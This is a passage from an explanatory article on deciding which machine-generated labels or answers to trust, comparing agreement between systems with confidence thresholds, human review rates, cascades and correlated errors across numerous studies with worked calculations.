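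Tong and colleagues trained classifiers with and without the filter on three collections of pictures, each time with and without another component of their method. The filter improved accuracy in all six comparisons, by between 3.3 and 9.9 percentage points. The largest gain, from 58.8% to 68.8%, was on a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The server replaced every rejected picture, so the gain came from better examples rather than a different number of them. But the researchers always turned the two conditions, matching labels and low entropy, on or off together, so the comparisons don't show how much each contributed.

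Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, used a much more permissive filter. They were training image classifiers to withstand tiny alterations designed to fool them, and supplemented a standard set of small pictures in ten categories with millions of generated ones. Their generator didn't supply labels, so one neural network, LaNet, labelled the pictures and a second, SplitNet, checked the labels. The filter kept a picture if the two networks chose the same category or if at least one had a confidence of 90% or more.

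This filter improved accuracy on altered pictures by only 0.1 percentage points, or about 10 of the 10,000 test pictures, which could easily be chance. It had little room to improve accuracy further, because the networks that Sehwag and colleagues tried as labellers disagreed on at most 10% of the generated pictures, and the filter removed only some of those. The researchers also tried thresholds of 50% and 75%, which discard fewer pictures, and found that 90% worked best.

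Wang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Zero-Label Language Learning*, instead removed only the outputs for which a classifier confidently predicted a different label. They prompted a language model to write texts with a given label, such as a negative film review, and trained the classifier on the results. During training, they used the same classifier to remove any text to which it gave a different label with confidence above a threshold. The threshold started at 0.9, because a classifier that has barely begun to learn is often wrong, and then fell gradually to 1/K, where K is the number of categories.

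Lowering the threshold makes this filter stricter, because the threshold applies to disagreements. At 1/K, practically any disagreement is enough to remove an example, so the filter began by rejecting only confident disagreement and ended up as the agreement-only rule. On film reviews, Wang and colleagues tested what happened if the threshold stopped falling earlier:

| Final threshold | Accuracy on film reviews |
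|---|---|
| No filter | 95.95% |
| 0.8 | 96.03% |
| 0.7 | 96.08% |
| 0.6 | 96.17% |
| 0.5 | 96.29% |

Accuracy rose at every step towards agreement only, by about a third of a percentage point in total. The filter also helped on the other five datasets. On the four datasets of business and product reviews, accuracy rose by between 0.16 and 0.34 points. On the fifth, a set of encyclopaedia articles sorted by topic, it rose from 96.47% to 99.21%, so the filter removed more than three-quarters of the trained classifier's errors. One risk is that the classifier, which learns from the same labels it checks, could learn to repeat a common mistake before the filter catches it.

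| Filter | Keeps an example if | Gain from the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | The labels match and entropy is at most 0.3 | 3.3 to 9.9 points |
| Sehwag and colleagues | The labels match or either network has at least 90% confidence | 0.1 points |
| Wang and colleagues | The labels match or the classifier's confidence is no higher than the threshold | 0.2 to 2.7 points |

The strictest filter had the largest gains, but the three studies used different generators, data and tests, so this doesn't show that stricter filters are better in general. A filter's effect depends heavily on how many bad examples there are to remove.

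Sehwag's filter keeps confident disagreements and Wang's removes them because the two were designed to catch different faults. When Sehwag and colleagues inspected pictures on which the networks disagreed, they found some so poor that even a person would struggle to say what they showed. Both networks tend to have low confidence on such pictures. Wang and colleagues were concerned about readable text with the wrong label, such as a favourable review that the generator was supposed to make negative. A good classifier should disagree with that label with high confidence. A developer who expects both faults has reason to use the stricter rule, which removes every disagreement and every low-confidence match.

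### Diagnoses from clinical notes

The medical system in *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* does send rejected outputs to a person. It reads hospital notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi and assigns each to one of six categories, such as spinal or hip problems. It accepts a diagnosis only if the confidence is at least 0.60 and the note passes both an evidence check and a language check. The evidence check compares the symptoms with a reference list that physicians have reviewed, and the language check looks for problems such as the wrong script or an abnormal mixture of scripts.

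The evidence check replaces agreement, but it is a looser test because the checker doesn't choose its own diagnosis, and the same symptoms could support more than one. The developers tried six thresholds from 0.50 to 0.75 on separate notes, then chose one and fixed it before the final test.

On a random sample of 5,000 notes, the system accepted 72.3% of its diagnoses, and 84.4% of those were right. Accepting everything would have given 71.5% accuracy. These percentages correspond to roughly the following counts:

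| | Accepted | Deferred | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis right | 3,051 | 524 | 3,575 |
| Diagnosis wrong | 564 | 861 | 1,425 |
| All | 3,615 | 1,385 | 5,000 |

Most of the deferred diagnoses were wrong, so a clinician would find about one error for every 1.6 notes reviewed. This uses reviewers' time efficiently, but the miss rate is still 40%, and nearly one in six accepted diagnoses is wrong. The figures cover all three conditions together, so they don't show how much the evidence check adds to the confidence threshold.

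These 5,000 notes may also overstate how many errors clinicians would usually find per note they review. On a measure that gives the six categories equal weight, the classifier scores 0.88 on notes in their natural proportions, but only 0.65 on these. Chance alone is unlikely to cause such a gap in a random sample of this size. If the higher score is more typical, the classifier would usually make fewer errors, and clinicians would probably have to read more notes to find each one.

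### Checking a support classifier

The two conditions can be separated in a test on customer messages. In *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation*, Tsymbalov (2025) studied a company whose classifier assigns messages in its Russian-language support chat to about 250 intents, such as asking for a price. Human annotators regularly check samples of the classifier's labels, and Tsymbalov tested whether language models could do this checking instead.

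The language model received a message and the classifier's label, and answered 1 if the label fitted and 0 if it didn't. Because it saw the label first, an answer of 1 meant that it judged the label to fit, not that it had chosen the same label independently. Its confidence was the probability it assigned to its answer. If this was below a threshold, the message went to a human annotator. Highly qualified experts provided the correct answers, but they were too expensive to use for routine checks.

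Tsymbalov defines coverage as the share of messages that get a confident answer, whether yes or no. Under the combined rule, only a confident "yes" would let a label pass, so coverage is lower. The published results for one model, Qwen2.5-32B, contain enough information to calculate it. Without a threshold, the model said "yes" to 88.37% of right labels and "no" to 56.06% of wrong ones, and 79.77% of its answers were correct. If r is the share of labels that were right, then

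0.8837 × r + 0.5606 × (1 − r) = 0.7977

which gives an r of about 0.73, so roughly 27 in every 100 labels were wrong. The same calculation for the 54% of messages with confident answers makes it possible to compare the rules, per 100 labels:

| Rule | Accepted | Missed errors | Accepted-set error | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100 | 27 | 27% | 100% |
| Confidence only | 54 | 15 | 27% | 56% |
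| Agreement only | 77 | 12 | 15% | 44% |
| Both | 35 | 2 | 6% | 8% |

Confidence alone did not help find wrong labels, since the 54 labels it accepted were wrong as often as the full 100. Among labels the model agreed with, however, applying the same threshold cut the error rate from 15% to 6%. As in the retailer's example, the confidence-only rule does badly because it accepts labels that the model confidently disagrees with.

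The improvement required many more reviews. If a person reviewed every "no", the agreement check alone would take 23 reviews and catch 15 errors, or 1.6 reviews per error. Adding the threshold would take 41 more reviews and catch about 10 more errors, or 4.3 reviews per error. Reviewing a random sample of the labels that passed the agreement check would take about 6.5 reviews per error, so the threshold is only about one and a half times as efficient as random review.

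The results for a second model, Llama 3.3 70B, are inconsistent. By the same arithmetic, about 22 labels were wrong among the confident answers but only 21 in the whole set, which is impossible if both figures describe the same messages. The results for human annotators imply that about 40 in every 100 labels were wrong. Some of the figures must therefore come from different samples or contain mistakes. Qwen's two sets of results are consistent with each other, but given the inconsistencies elsewhere, the table above is best treated as a rough estimate.

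Tsymbalov also found that the threshold became much less useful if the model reasoned in writing before it answered. Without written reasoning, the threshold set aside 46% of the messages and reduced the share of wrong labels among those that got a "yes" from 15.3% to 6.0%. With written reasoning, it set aside 53%, but the share fell only from 14.9% to 13.9%, because Qwen's probabilities had moved towards 0 and 1 whether or not its argument was sound. A developer who lets a verifier reason to improve its answers may therefore lose the confidence score that the combined rule depends on.

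The final version averaged the probabilities from Qwen and Llama. Both models had access to relevant company documents, and Qwen was trained further on examples of good reasoning. This version gave confident answers for 65% of the messages, and 83.3% of those answers matched the experts'. The company's regular annotators matched the experts on 81.7% of the same messages and 80.2% of the whole set, so they matched the experts on only about 77% of the remaining messages, which were left for them to label.

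## Is agreement or confidence the better sign that an output is right?

A fair comparison of two signs needs a measure that doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. Researchers usually use AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A score that always ranks right outputs above wrong ones has an AUROC of 1, and a score that does no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5. Below 0.5, the score tends to rank wrong outputs above right ones.

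Suppose three right outputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.6. They form six pairs, each with one right and one wrong output. The right output scores higher in four pairs, ties in one and scores lower in one, so the AUROC is 4.5 ÷ 6 = 0.75.

### Four readers of chemical drawings

Chemists publish molecules as drawings, which software must turn into text before a computer can search them. In *VERDICT*, Guan, Dong and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to tell which of these readings to trust. They ran four recognisers with different designs on 263 drawings from chemistry journals for which they knew the right structure. Because the same molecule can be written in several ways, they converted the readings to standard identifiers before comparing them. The system then chose the structure with the most votes and used the number of votes as the agreement score.

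The vote count was a better sign that a reading was right than the confidence of one recogniser, MolScribe, with an AUROC of 0.916 compared with 0.666. MolScribe's confidence averaged 0.876 on right readings and 0.810 on wrong ones, so the scores for the two groups overlapped a lot.

Guan and colleagues also tried redrawing the predicted molecule and comparing the new picture with the original, pixel by pixel. This gave an AUROC of 0.547, barely better than chance, probably because two drawings of the same molecule can differ in font, spacing and layout. Having a recogniser read the redrawn picture worked better, with AUROCs from 0.566 to 0.808 depending on the recogniser. DECIMER was the most consistent of the three tested, repeating its first answer for 92.2% of the drawings, but it had the lowest AUROC because it repeated wrong answers as reliably as correct ones.

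The published accuracy figures are detailed enough to recover the counts behind the vote:

| Votes for the winning structure | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 43 | 10.4% |
| 2 | 56 | 22 | 71.8% |
| 3 | 77 | 1 | 98.7% |
| 4 | 58 | 1 | 98.3% |
| All | 196 | 67 | 74.5% |

These counts also reproduce the AUROC. There are 196 × 67 = 13,132 pairs of one right and one wrong reading. The right reading has more votes in 11,241 pairs and ties in 1,582. Counting each tie as half gives (11,241 + 791) ÷ 13,132 = 0.916.

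A minimum number of votes works like a threshold:

| Votes required | Coverage | Accuracy of accepted readings | Missed errors | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 4 | 81.7% | 88.8% | 24 | 36% |
| 3 of 4 | 52.1% | 98.5% | 2 | 3% |
| 4 of 4 | 22.4% | 98.3% | 1 | 1.5% |

Requiring three votes instead of two defers 78 more drawings and catches 22 more errors, or about 3.5 reviews per error. Requiring four votes instead of three defers another 78 drawings but catches only one more error. Accuracy doesn't improve with the fourth vote, and coverage falls by more than half.

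The gap between 0.916 and 0.666 overstates the case for agreement, since the vote draws on four programs and the confidence score on one. The result shows that a vote among four programs is a better sign than one program's confidence score. It doesn't show that agreement between just two programs would be better too, or how well the pooled confidence of all four would have done. Guan and colleagues chose their vote thresholds on the same 263 drawings, so they calculated lower bounds on accuracy that allow for this.

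Without any adjustment, the three-vote rule was still between 95.8% and 99.2% accurate on three other collections, which included patent figures and hand-drawn structures.

### A vote count needs a number of voters

Guan and colleagues then added a fifth recogniser but kept the three-vote rule. On the journal drawings, coverage rose from 52.5% to 67.3% and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 95.5%. (The four-recogniser figures differ slightly from those above because this test used a newer version of the software.) The rule had become easier to pass, because three votes now meant 60% agreement instead of 75%. The drop in accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the new recogniser performed badly.

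Requiring all four of the original recognisers to agree accepted 22.8% of the drawings at 98.3% accuracy. With a fifth voter, a four-vote rule accepted 42.2% at 99.1%. The extra voter nearly doubled the number of drawings accepted at about the same accuracy, but only after the rule changed. "Accepted with three votes" therefore means little without the number of voters, and anyone who adds or removes a voter needs to test the threshold again.

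Not all of the 48 drawings that failed the two-vote rule needed a person. Guan and colleagues gave them to GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, which read 20 correctly. Accepting its answers raised coverage from 81.7% to 92.0% and lowered accuracy from 88.8% to 87.2%. In an earlier trial on different drawings, an older model, GPT-4o, had read only 1 of 15 correctly.

GPT-5.5 was 29 percentage points more accurate than the recognisers' answer on drawings where no two recognisers agreed, but 15 to 26 points less accurate where two or more did. It therefore couldn't have replaced the vote, but a low vote count identified the drawings on which a different kind of model was worth using.

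### Calibration is not ranking

A confidence score can fail in two separate ways. It can put outputs in the wrong order, which AUROC measures, or it can give numbers that don't match how often the outputs are right, which is poor calibration. Imagine two verifiers that each label the same 200 messages and get 140 right:

| Verifier | Confidence | Messages | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
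| A | 0.95 | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| A | 0.85 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| B | 0.70 | 200 | 140 | 70% |

The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups outputs with similar confidence and averages the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. Verifier A's gaps are 5 and 35 points, so its calibration error is 0.20. Verifier B's is zero.

Verifier A is still the more useful filter. A threshold of 0.9 accepts half of its labels, and 90% of those are right. Its AUROC is 0.74, compared with 0.5 for Verifier B, for which any threshold accepts either all of the labels or none.

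In real models too, confidence scores can become better calibrated without getting better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) recalibrated the confidence scores of nine language models on mathematics and general knowledge questions. The average calibration error fell from 0.197 to 0.069, but AUROC, which measures that separation, went from 0.655 to 0.647.

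Whether confidence scores need to be calibrated or only rank outputs well depends on how the threshold is chosen. A manager who sets τ at 0.95 because 5% errors seem acceptable is relying on calibration. One who tests several thresholds on messages with known answers and keeps the one that works needs only a good ranking. But the accuracy at that threshold may change when the material does. In the chemistry project, structures with exactly two votes were right 71.8% of the time on the journal drawings. When a chemist checked a sample from a larger collection of articles, the figure was 95.8%, excluding the few structures the chemist couldn't judge. Structures with three or more votes were right more often in both sets, so the ranking held even though accuracy at two votes differed by 24 percentage points.

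### Where a language model's confidence comes from

A developer can get a confidence score from a language model in at least three ways. They can read the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its answer, ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives the same answer. Researchers call the last method self-consistency.

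Zollo and colleagues compared all three across 36 combinations of model and dataset:

| Source of confidence | Average AUROC | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.655 | 0.197 |
| Stated percentage | 0.635 | 0.268 |
| Agreement with 100 repeated answers | 0.836 | 0.090 |

Repetition clearly worked better, but it required 100 extra answers per question. At that rate, a retailer with 10,000 messages a day would run its verifier a million times a day.

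The small gap between the first two rows shouldn't carry much weight, because token probabilities depend on the text that comes before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each model's answers and stated percentages fixed and changed only the prompt under which they read the token probabilities. After a bare question, token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.568, compared with 0.702 for the stated percentages. Under the prompt that had produced the answers, token probabilities reached 0.757. They ranked answers better under that prompt than after the bare question in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, so a developer who uses token probabilities should probably read them under the original prompt.

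Self-consistency can also mislead, because a model can repeat the same wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed data from 53 people on a graduate computing course, who had collected 50 answers to each question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers matched in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. The larger model was more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini but not right more often, as the smaller model reached the same level of agreement in 62% of cases and was wrong in 36% of those.

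These models date from 2025, and the questions were hard for them, so the error rates would be lower for a current model on customer messages. As in DECIMER, repetition exposes mistakes that vary between attempts but misses those that a model makes every time.

Ding also found that consistency tracked correctness better on competition mathematics, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, than on the four-option questions in all six comparisons. One likely reason is that wrong answers are less likely to match when there are a thousand possibilities. If so, a match is stronger evidence of correctness when a verifier chooses among 250 categories than when it chooses among four.

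### What happens when confidence is the filter

The most direct test of a confidence score is to check whether the most confident answers are more accurate than the rest. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (Cacioli, April 2026) did this for 20 models on 524 test items. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet on it. The two choices together gave a four-level confidence score.

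Keeping only the most confident 30% of answers raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 92.7% to 98.7%, but lowered DeepSeek-R1's from 85.3% to 55.1%. On the most confident 10%, R1's accuracy was 11.3%. R1 kept only 18.1% of its answers and withdrew the rest. Of the answers it kept, 25.3% were right, compared with 98.6% of those it withdrew.

R1's AUROC was 0.031, so its score carried a lot of information, but in reverse. Inverting the score would give an AUROC of 0.969, better than any other model in the study. R1 may have interpreted the choice differently from the other models, although Cacioli's results don't establish this. A filter that trusted the label "confident" would have selected errors, but a developer would have noticed the problem straight away by testing R1 on items with known answers.

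Most models fell between these extremes. The 14 models whose scores passed Cacioli's checks had an average AUROC of 0.624, and keeping only the 70% of answers they were most confident in raised accuracy by 3.1 points on average.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, tested Jev, a model closer to the verifier in the combined rule. Jev, which the company TypeSafe released in September 2026, is a "decision model" that takes a text and a list of permitted labels and returns a probability for each label. Ibrahim and Zaki ran it on 18 social science tasks, such as detecting misinformation or rating politeness, and based their main results on 15 of them.

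On the median task, Jev gave a confidence of at least 0.9 to 37.6% of items, and the median accuracy on those items was 81.5%. Its median accuracy on all items was 61.0%, so the threshold helped, but a confidence of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of being right. The accuracy of confident labels also varied widely between tasks. It was 97.5% for figures of speech and 61.1% for predicting whether a conversation would turn toxic.

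The worst case was a task about empathy in conversations between people supporting one another. Jev was at least 90% confident on 78% of the items and right on 38.3% of those. Its accuracy on the whole task was 37.1%, so the threshold raised accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points. A team that had checked the threshold on figures of speech and then applied it to empathy would have accepted mostly wrong labels.

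Ibrahim and Zaki also asked 19 language models to state a confidence with each label. The same threshold of 0.9 produced very different filters:

| Model | Coverage at 0.9 | Accuracy of accepted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.5% | 94.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.2% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.9% | 86.2% |
| Jev | 37.6% | 81.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.2% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 86.2% | 63.7% |

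These figures are medians across tasks. If a company replaced Sonnet 5 with GPT-5.6 Luna as its verifier and left τ at 0.9, it would review one label in seven instead of nine in ten, and more than a third of the labels it accepted would be wrong.

### Scores that barely move

A threshold helps little when a model gives nearly every answer the same confidence. In Cacioli's test, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 96.6% of its answers. It was right on 94.3% of the answers it kept and 94.4% of those it withdrew. Qwen 80B Think withdrew only five of its 524 answers. Even among the 14 models that passed the checks, those that kept more of their answers tended to have a lower AUROC.

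*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a similar case in which Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, stated its highest level of confidence on 97.7% of test questions and was right on 57.2%. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, while a measure of how evenly it spread its token probabilities reached 0.701. The token probabilities therefore contained information about correctness that was missing from the stated confidence.

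Smoothing a stated score with digit probabilities, as Merdjanovska and colleagues did, can recover some of it. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) starts the confidence score with "0." and reads the probability of each possible next digit. It then averages the values those digits stand for:

c = Σ P(d) × (d ÷ 10 + 0.05)

P(d) is the probability of digit d, the sum runs from 0 to 9, and the 0.05 moves each value to the middle of its range. Suppose a model writes "0.9" twice. The first time, the digit 9 has a probability of 0.95 and 8 has 0.05, which gives a score of 0.945. The second time, 9 has 0.5, 7 has 0.3 and 4 has 0.2, which gives 0.79. Only the first score passes a threshold of 0.9.

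The calculation requires token probabilities, which many companies don't provide. None of the services through which Ibrahim and Zaki ran their 19 language models returned usable ones. When a verifier's token probabilities aren't available, the remaining options are to use the confidence percentage it writes in its answer, ask it the same question several times, or use a second model.

### When a confidence threshold is enough

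A cascade runs a cheap model first and passes some items on to a more expensive one. It poses the same problem as human review, with the second model in the reviewer's place. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, worked out the best possible rule for deciding which items to pass on. If P₁ is the chance that the first model is right about an item, and P₂ the chance that the second is, the cascade should defer when

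P₂ − P₁ > c

where c is the cost of consulting the second model, measured against the cost of an error. If an error costs ten times as much as a consultation, c is 0.1.

A confidence threshold uses only P₁, the first model's chance of being right. Suppose the first model has a 60% chance of being right about one message, and the second model has a 95% chance. On another message, their chances are 40% and 42%. Deferring the first message to the second model gains 35 points, and deferring the second gains 2. If a deferral must gain more than 10 points to be worthwhile (c = 0.1), only the first message is worth deferring, but a confidence threshold would defer the second one sooner because its P₁ is lower.

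Jitkrittum and colleagues proved that a threshold on P₁ gives the best available trade-offs if P₁ ranks items in the same order as P₁ − P₂. In the simplest case, the second model is equally likely to be right on every item, so P₂ is constant and subtracting it doesn't change the order. Chow's 1970 rejection rule corresponds to a second stage that is always right.

They also tested three situations in which the condition fails:

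- **The second model is a specialist.** They paired a general image classifier with one trained mostly on dogs. A confidence threshold sent the specialist difficult pictures of everything else, which it was bad at.
- **Some of the labels are random.** They scrambled the training labels for 10 or 25 of 100 categories. The first model had low confidence on those pictures, so the threshold deferred them, but the second model couldn't do any better.
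- **The mix of items changes.** They trained both models on data in which some categories were rare and tested them on an even mix. The larger model coped better with the rare categories, and the first model's confidence didn't reflect that.

In each situation, training a small network to predict from the first model's probabilities whether the second would do better improved the trade-off. Where both models were good generalists, the simple threshold worked about as well. The small network could also overfit, doing well on its training examples and worse on new ones.

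The proof is about the true P₁, which nobody knows. Agreement and a model's confidence are both estimates of it, and the empathy task shows how poor the estimate from confidence can be.

### Agreement in cascades

Kolawole, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference*, replaced the single small model with several. The cascade accepts an answer if enough of them agree on it, and otherwise uses a larger model. Their main argument is that anyone can compare answers, whereas ready-made models often have poorly calibrated confidence scores and commercial services may not reveal scores at all.

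They call a rule safe if the share of all items that it both accepts and gets wrong is at most some small number ε. This share is the generalized risk of Traub and colleagues. A safe rule limits how much accuracy the cascade can lose. Every error is either one that the rule accepted, which happens on at most ε of items, or one that the large model made on a deferred item, which can't happen more often than the large model errs overall. Therefore

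cascade's error rate ≤ large model's error rate + ε

The argument works for any rule that meets the condition, including one based on confidence. Whether agreement meets it is a matter for testing.

If the small models run one after another, the cost relative to always using the large model is the number of small models times their relative price, plus the fraction of items deferred to the large model. For example, if three small models each cost 1/25 as much as the large one and 20% of items are deferred, the relative cost is 3 ÷ 25 + 0.20 = 0.32, a saving of 68%.

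On a range of image and language tasks, agreement-based cascades were usually one or two percentage points more accurate than the alternatives, including a confidence-based cascade, for the same amount of computing. However, this comparison assumed that running the small models in parallel takes no more computing than running one. Some of the gain also came from the group giving better answers than a single model, rather than from better decisions about when to defer.

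Kolawole and colleagues expect agreement to help in the three situations where Jitkrittum and colleagues found confidence inadequate. It may well give a better estimate of P₁ there, but agreement among the small models gives no information about P₂, so it can't show that the large model is a specialist in something else or that the labels are random.

*Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith, 2025) separates the two effects better. This later study extended the method to translations, summaries and written answers, and measured how similar the answers were in wording or meaning. On three of the four main tasks, agreement beat the best cascade based on token probabilities. When answering questions about a given passage with 40% of the large model's computing budget, the agreement method was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 82.3% for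 the token-probability cascade. The large model alone scored 82.7%.

Token probabilities were a better sign than agreement on the fourth task, trivia questions without a source text, by 77.6% to 75.0%. The answers were a few words long, and only one of the small models was reasonably good at the task. The others disagreed with it so often that disagreement was a weak sign that an answer was wrong.

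One of the smaller experiments closely resembles the combined rule. Soiffer and colleagues translated with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and used a second model, a third of that size, only to check whether the two models' translations were similar. On German to French, they scored each deferral rule by average translation quality over all deferral rates. Deferring at random scored 0.613, deferring based on the first model's token probabilities scored 0.626, and deferring based on similarity to the weaker model's translation scored 0.631. A verifier that is weaker than the producer can therefore predict the producer's mistakes better than the producer's own confidence does, although the difference here was small.

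Cascades based on confidence have also had good results. Ibrahim and Zaki kept Jev's label when its confidence was at least 0.8 and sent the rest to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The cascade had a median accuracy of 67.4%, against 67.8% for Gemini alone, and cost 56% as much. When they used the weaker Gemma 4 31B as the second model and a threshold of 0.5, the cascade was more accurate than Gemma alone (63.8% against 62.6%) because the two models made different mistakes.

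The first stage doesn't need a finely graded score either. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) checked academic references for fabrication. A program looked each one up in databases and returned "verified", "hallucinated" or "uncertain", and only the uncertain ones went to Claude Sonnet 4.6. This cascade caught 99.0% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the good ones. When Sonnet handled every reference and could call the program as a tool, it caught as many bad references but wrongly flagged 43.1% of the good ones. The team had developed the program alongside the test, so they treat the cascade's result as an upper limit.

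### When the second signal adds information

Agreement and confidence are both evidence of how likely the producer's label is to be right. Once you know one, the other adds information only if it still separates right labels from wrong ones. In the retailer's harder inbox, each adds information beyond the other.

AUROC puts a figure on the gain for those 1,000 invented messages:

| Score | AUROC |
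|---|---|
| Confidence only (high or low) | 0.70 |
| Agreement only (yes or no) | 0.80 |
| Both, ranked from confident agreement to confident disagreement | 0.86 |

Agreement with one verifier is a crude score because it can only be yes or no. Confidence can then divide a large group of matching labels into safer and riskier ones, as it did in the support-chat study.

When several different verifiers agree on an output, a confidence threshold may have few errors left to catch. Only 2 of the 137 chemical structures with three or more votes were wrong. A threshold would be more useful among the 78 structures with exactly two votes, of which 22 were wrong.

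Confidence also adds little if it hardly varies, as with Gemma 3 4B, or if it varies for reasons mostly unrelated to correctness, as with the support-chat verifier once it wrote out its reasoning. If higher confidence goes with more errors, as with R1, a confidence threshold would make the accepted set worse.

Combining signals of the same kind may not help much. Ding combined self-consistency with two ways of asking the model how sure it was, on 50 questions. The combination's correlation with correctness was 0.30, against 0.31 for self-consistency alone. Its average error across levels of coverage fell from 0.44 to 0.37, but 50 questions are too few to rule out chance. All three signals came from the same model, so they could easily miss the same errors.

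A company can check its own verifier by sampling labels on which the two systems agree, finding the right answers, and comparing the error rates above and below τ. If the rates are about the same, the labels in this sample that the threshold sends to human review are about as likely to be wrong as those it accepts. The sample must contain enough errors for a reliable comparison. The chemical structures with three votes and those with four had one error each, too few to tell whether the fourth vote made any difference.

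## Why do some wrong outputs still pass?

A wrong output passes the combined rule only if the verifier makes the same mistake with enough confidence. How often that happens depends on how many items the verifier gets wrong and which ones.

### How many errors two systems share

Suppose the retailer sorts messages into ten categories. The producer's error rate, e₁, is 10%, and the verifier's, e₂, is 15%. In the simplest case, their errors are independent: the verifier is no more likely to fail on a message the producer got wrong than on any other. Both are then wrong on e₁ × e₂ of the messages, or 1.5%. If the errors are also spread evenly over the wrong categories, of which there are K − 1, the two wrong labels match once in every K − 1 cases. Therefore

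shared-error rate = e₁ × e₂ ÷ (K − 1)

which is 0.10 × 0.15 ÷ 9, or about 0.17% of messages.

Real classifiers often fail on the same messages and in the same way. Let q be the share of the producer's wrong outputs on which the verifier is also wrong, and m the share of those on which it picks the same wrong label. Then, whether or not the errors are independent,

shared-error rate = e₁ × q × m

If q is 40% and m is 60%, the rate is 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.60, or 2.4%, about fourteen times as high. In 10,000 messages, the two cases look like this:

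| | Independent, evenly spread errors | Related errors |
|---|---|---|
| Producer wrong | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Verifier wrong too | 150 | 400 |
| Same wrong label | 17 | 240 |

The verifier makes 1,500 errors in both cases, so the retailer can't tell from its accuracy alone which case applies. Matching labels explain more of the difference than how often both models are wrong. The verifier fails on 2.7 times as many of the producer's errors, but when both are wrong, their labels match 5.4 times as often.

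With only two categories, models that are wrong on the same item must choose the same wrong label, so m is always 100%. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four language models answered 3,000 yes/no questions about the world's writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them, or 5.7%.

Two systems can have related errors without influencing each other, because some items are harder for both. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 messages are badly written. The producer gets 55% of these and 5% of the rest wrong, while the verifier gets 60% of these and 10% of the rest wrong. Their overall error rates are still 10% and 15%. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both are wrong on 330 of the hard messages and 45 of the easy ones, for a total of 375 joint failures, compared with 150 if their errors were independent across all messages.

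*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found this pattern in rough numerical estimates. When one model answered a question several times, the answers varied around their average almost independently. But the average errors of two models were strongly correlated from question to question, at 0.827, or about 0.65 when extreme values had less influence (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The models may have learned from similar text, the questions may have been misleading, or the answer key may have been wrong, but the correlations don't show which.

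### Why a threshold leaves some of them in

A threshold removes the shared errors on which the verifier has low confidence. If h is the share on which its confidence is at least τ, then

miss rate = q × m × h

In the retailer's harder inbox, q × m was 30% and h was 40% (12 out of 30). Multiplying them gives the earlier miss rate of 12%.

When the AI and the verifier agree on the same wrong label, raising the confidence threshold catches more of these errors only if some of them have a confidence below the new threshold. If the verifier gives a wrong label a confidence of 0.97, only a threshold above 0.97 will stop it, and that threshold also sends every right label with a confidence of 0.97 or less to human review. A verifier that has learned a wrong rule can be as confident as one that has learned the right rule. For example, if most old messages containing the word "refund" were about returns,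 both systems may confidently send a billing complaint about a refund to the returns desk.

Ding found signs of this in a comparison of GPT-4.1 and Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. On the 12 shared wrong answers, average consistency across repeated attempts was about 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for Claude. A consistency threshold of 0.75 would probably have let many of them through. With so few cases, though, the models' tendency to choose the same wrong option could have been due to chance.

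### How alike are the mistakes of different models?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, which is m in the formula above. They used the published answers of 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company HuggingFace and 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard:

| | HuggingFace | Helm |
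|---|---|---|
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Pairs of models above the random rate | 100% | 97.5% |

The random rate is lower on HuggingFace because most of its questions have ten options, while those on Helm have four.

More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. On Helm, if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement when both were wrong was 13.5 percentage points higher. Coming from the same company added only 2.2 points. On HuggingFace, the same accuracy difference added 5.0 points, coming from the same company added 6.6, and sharing a basic architecture added 7.6.

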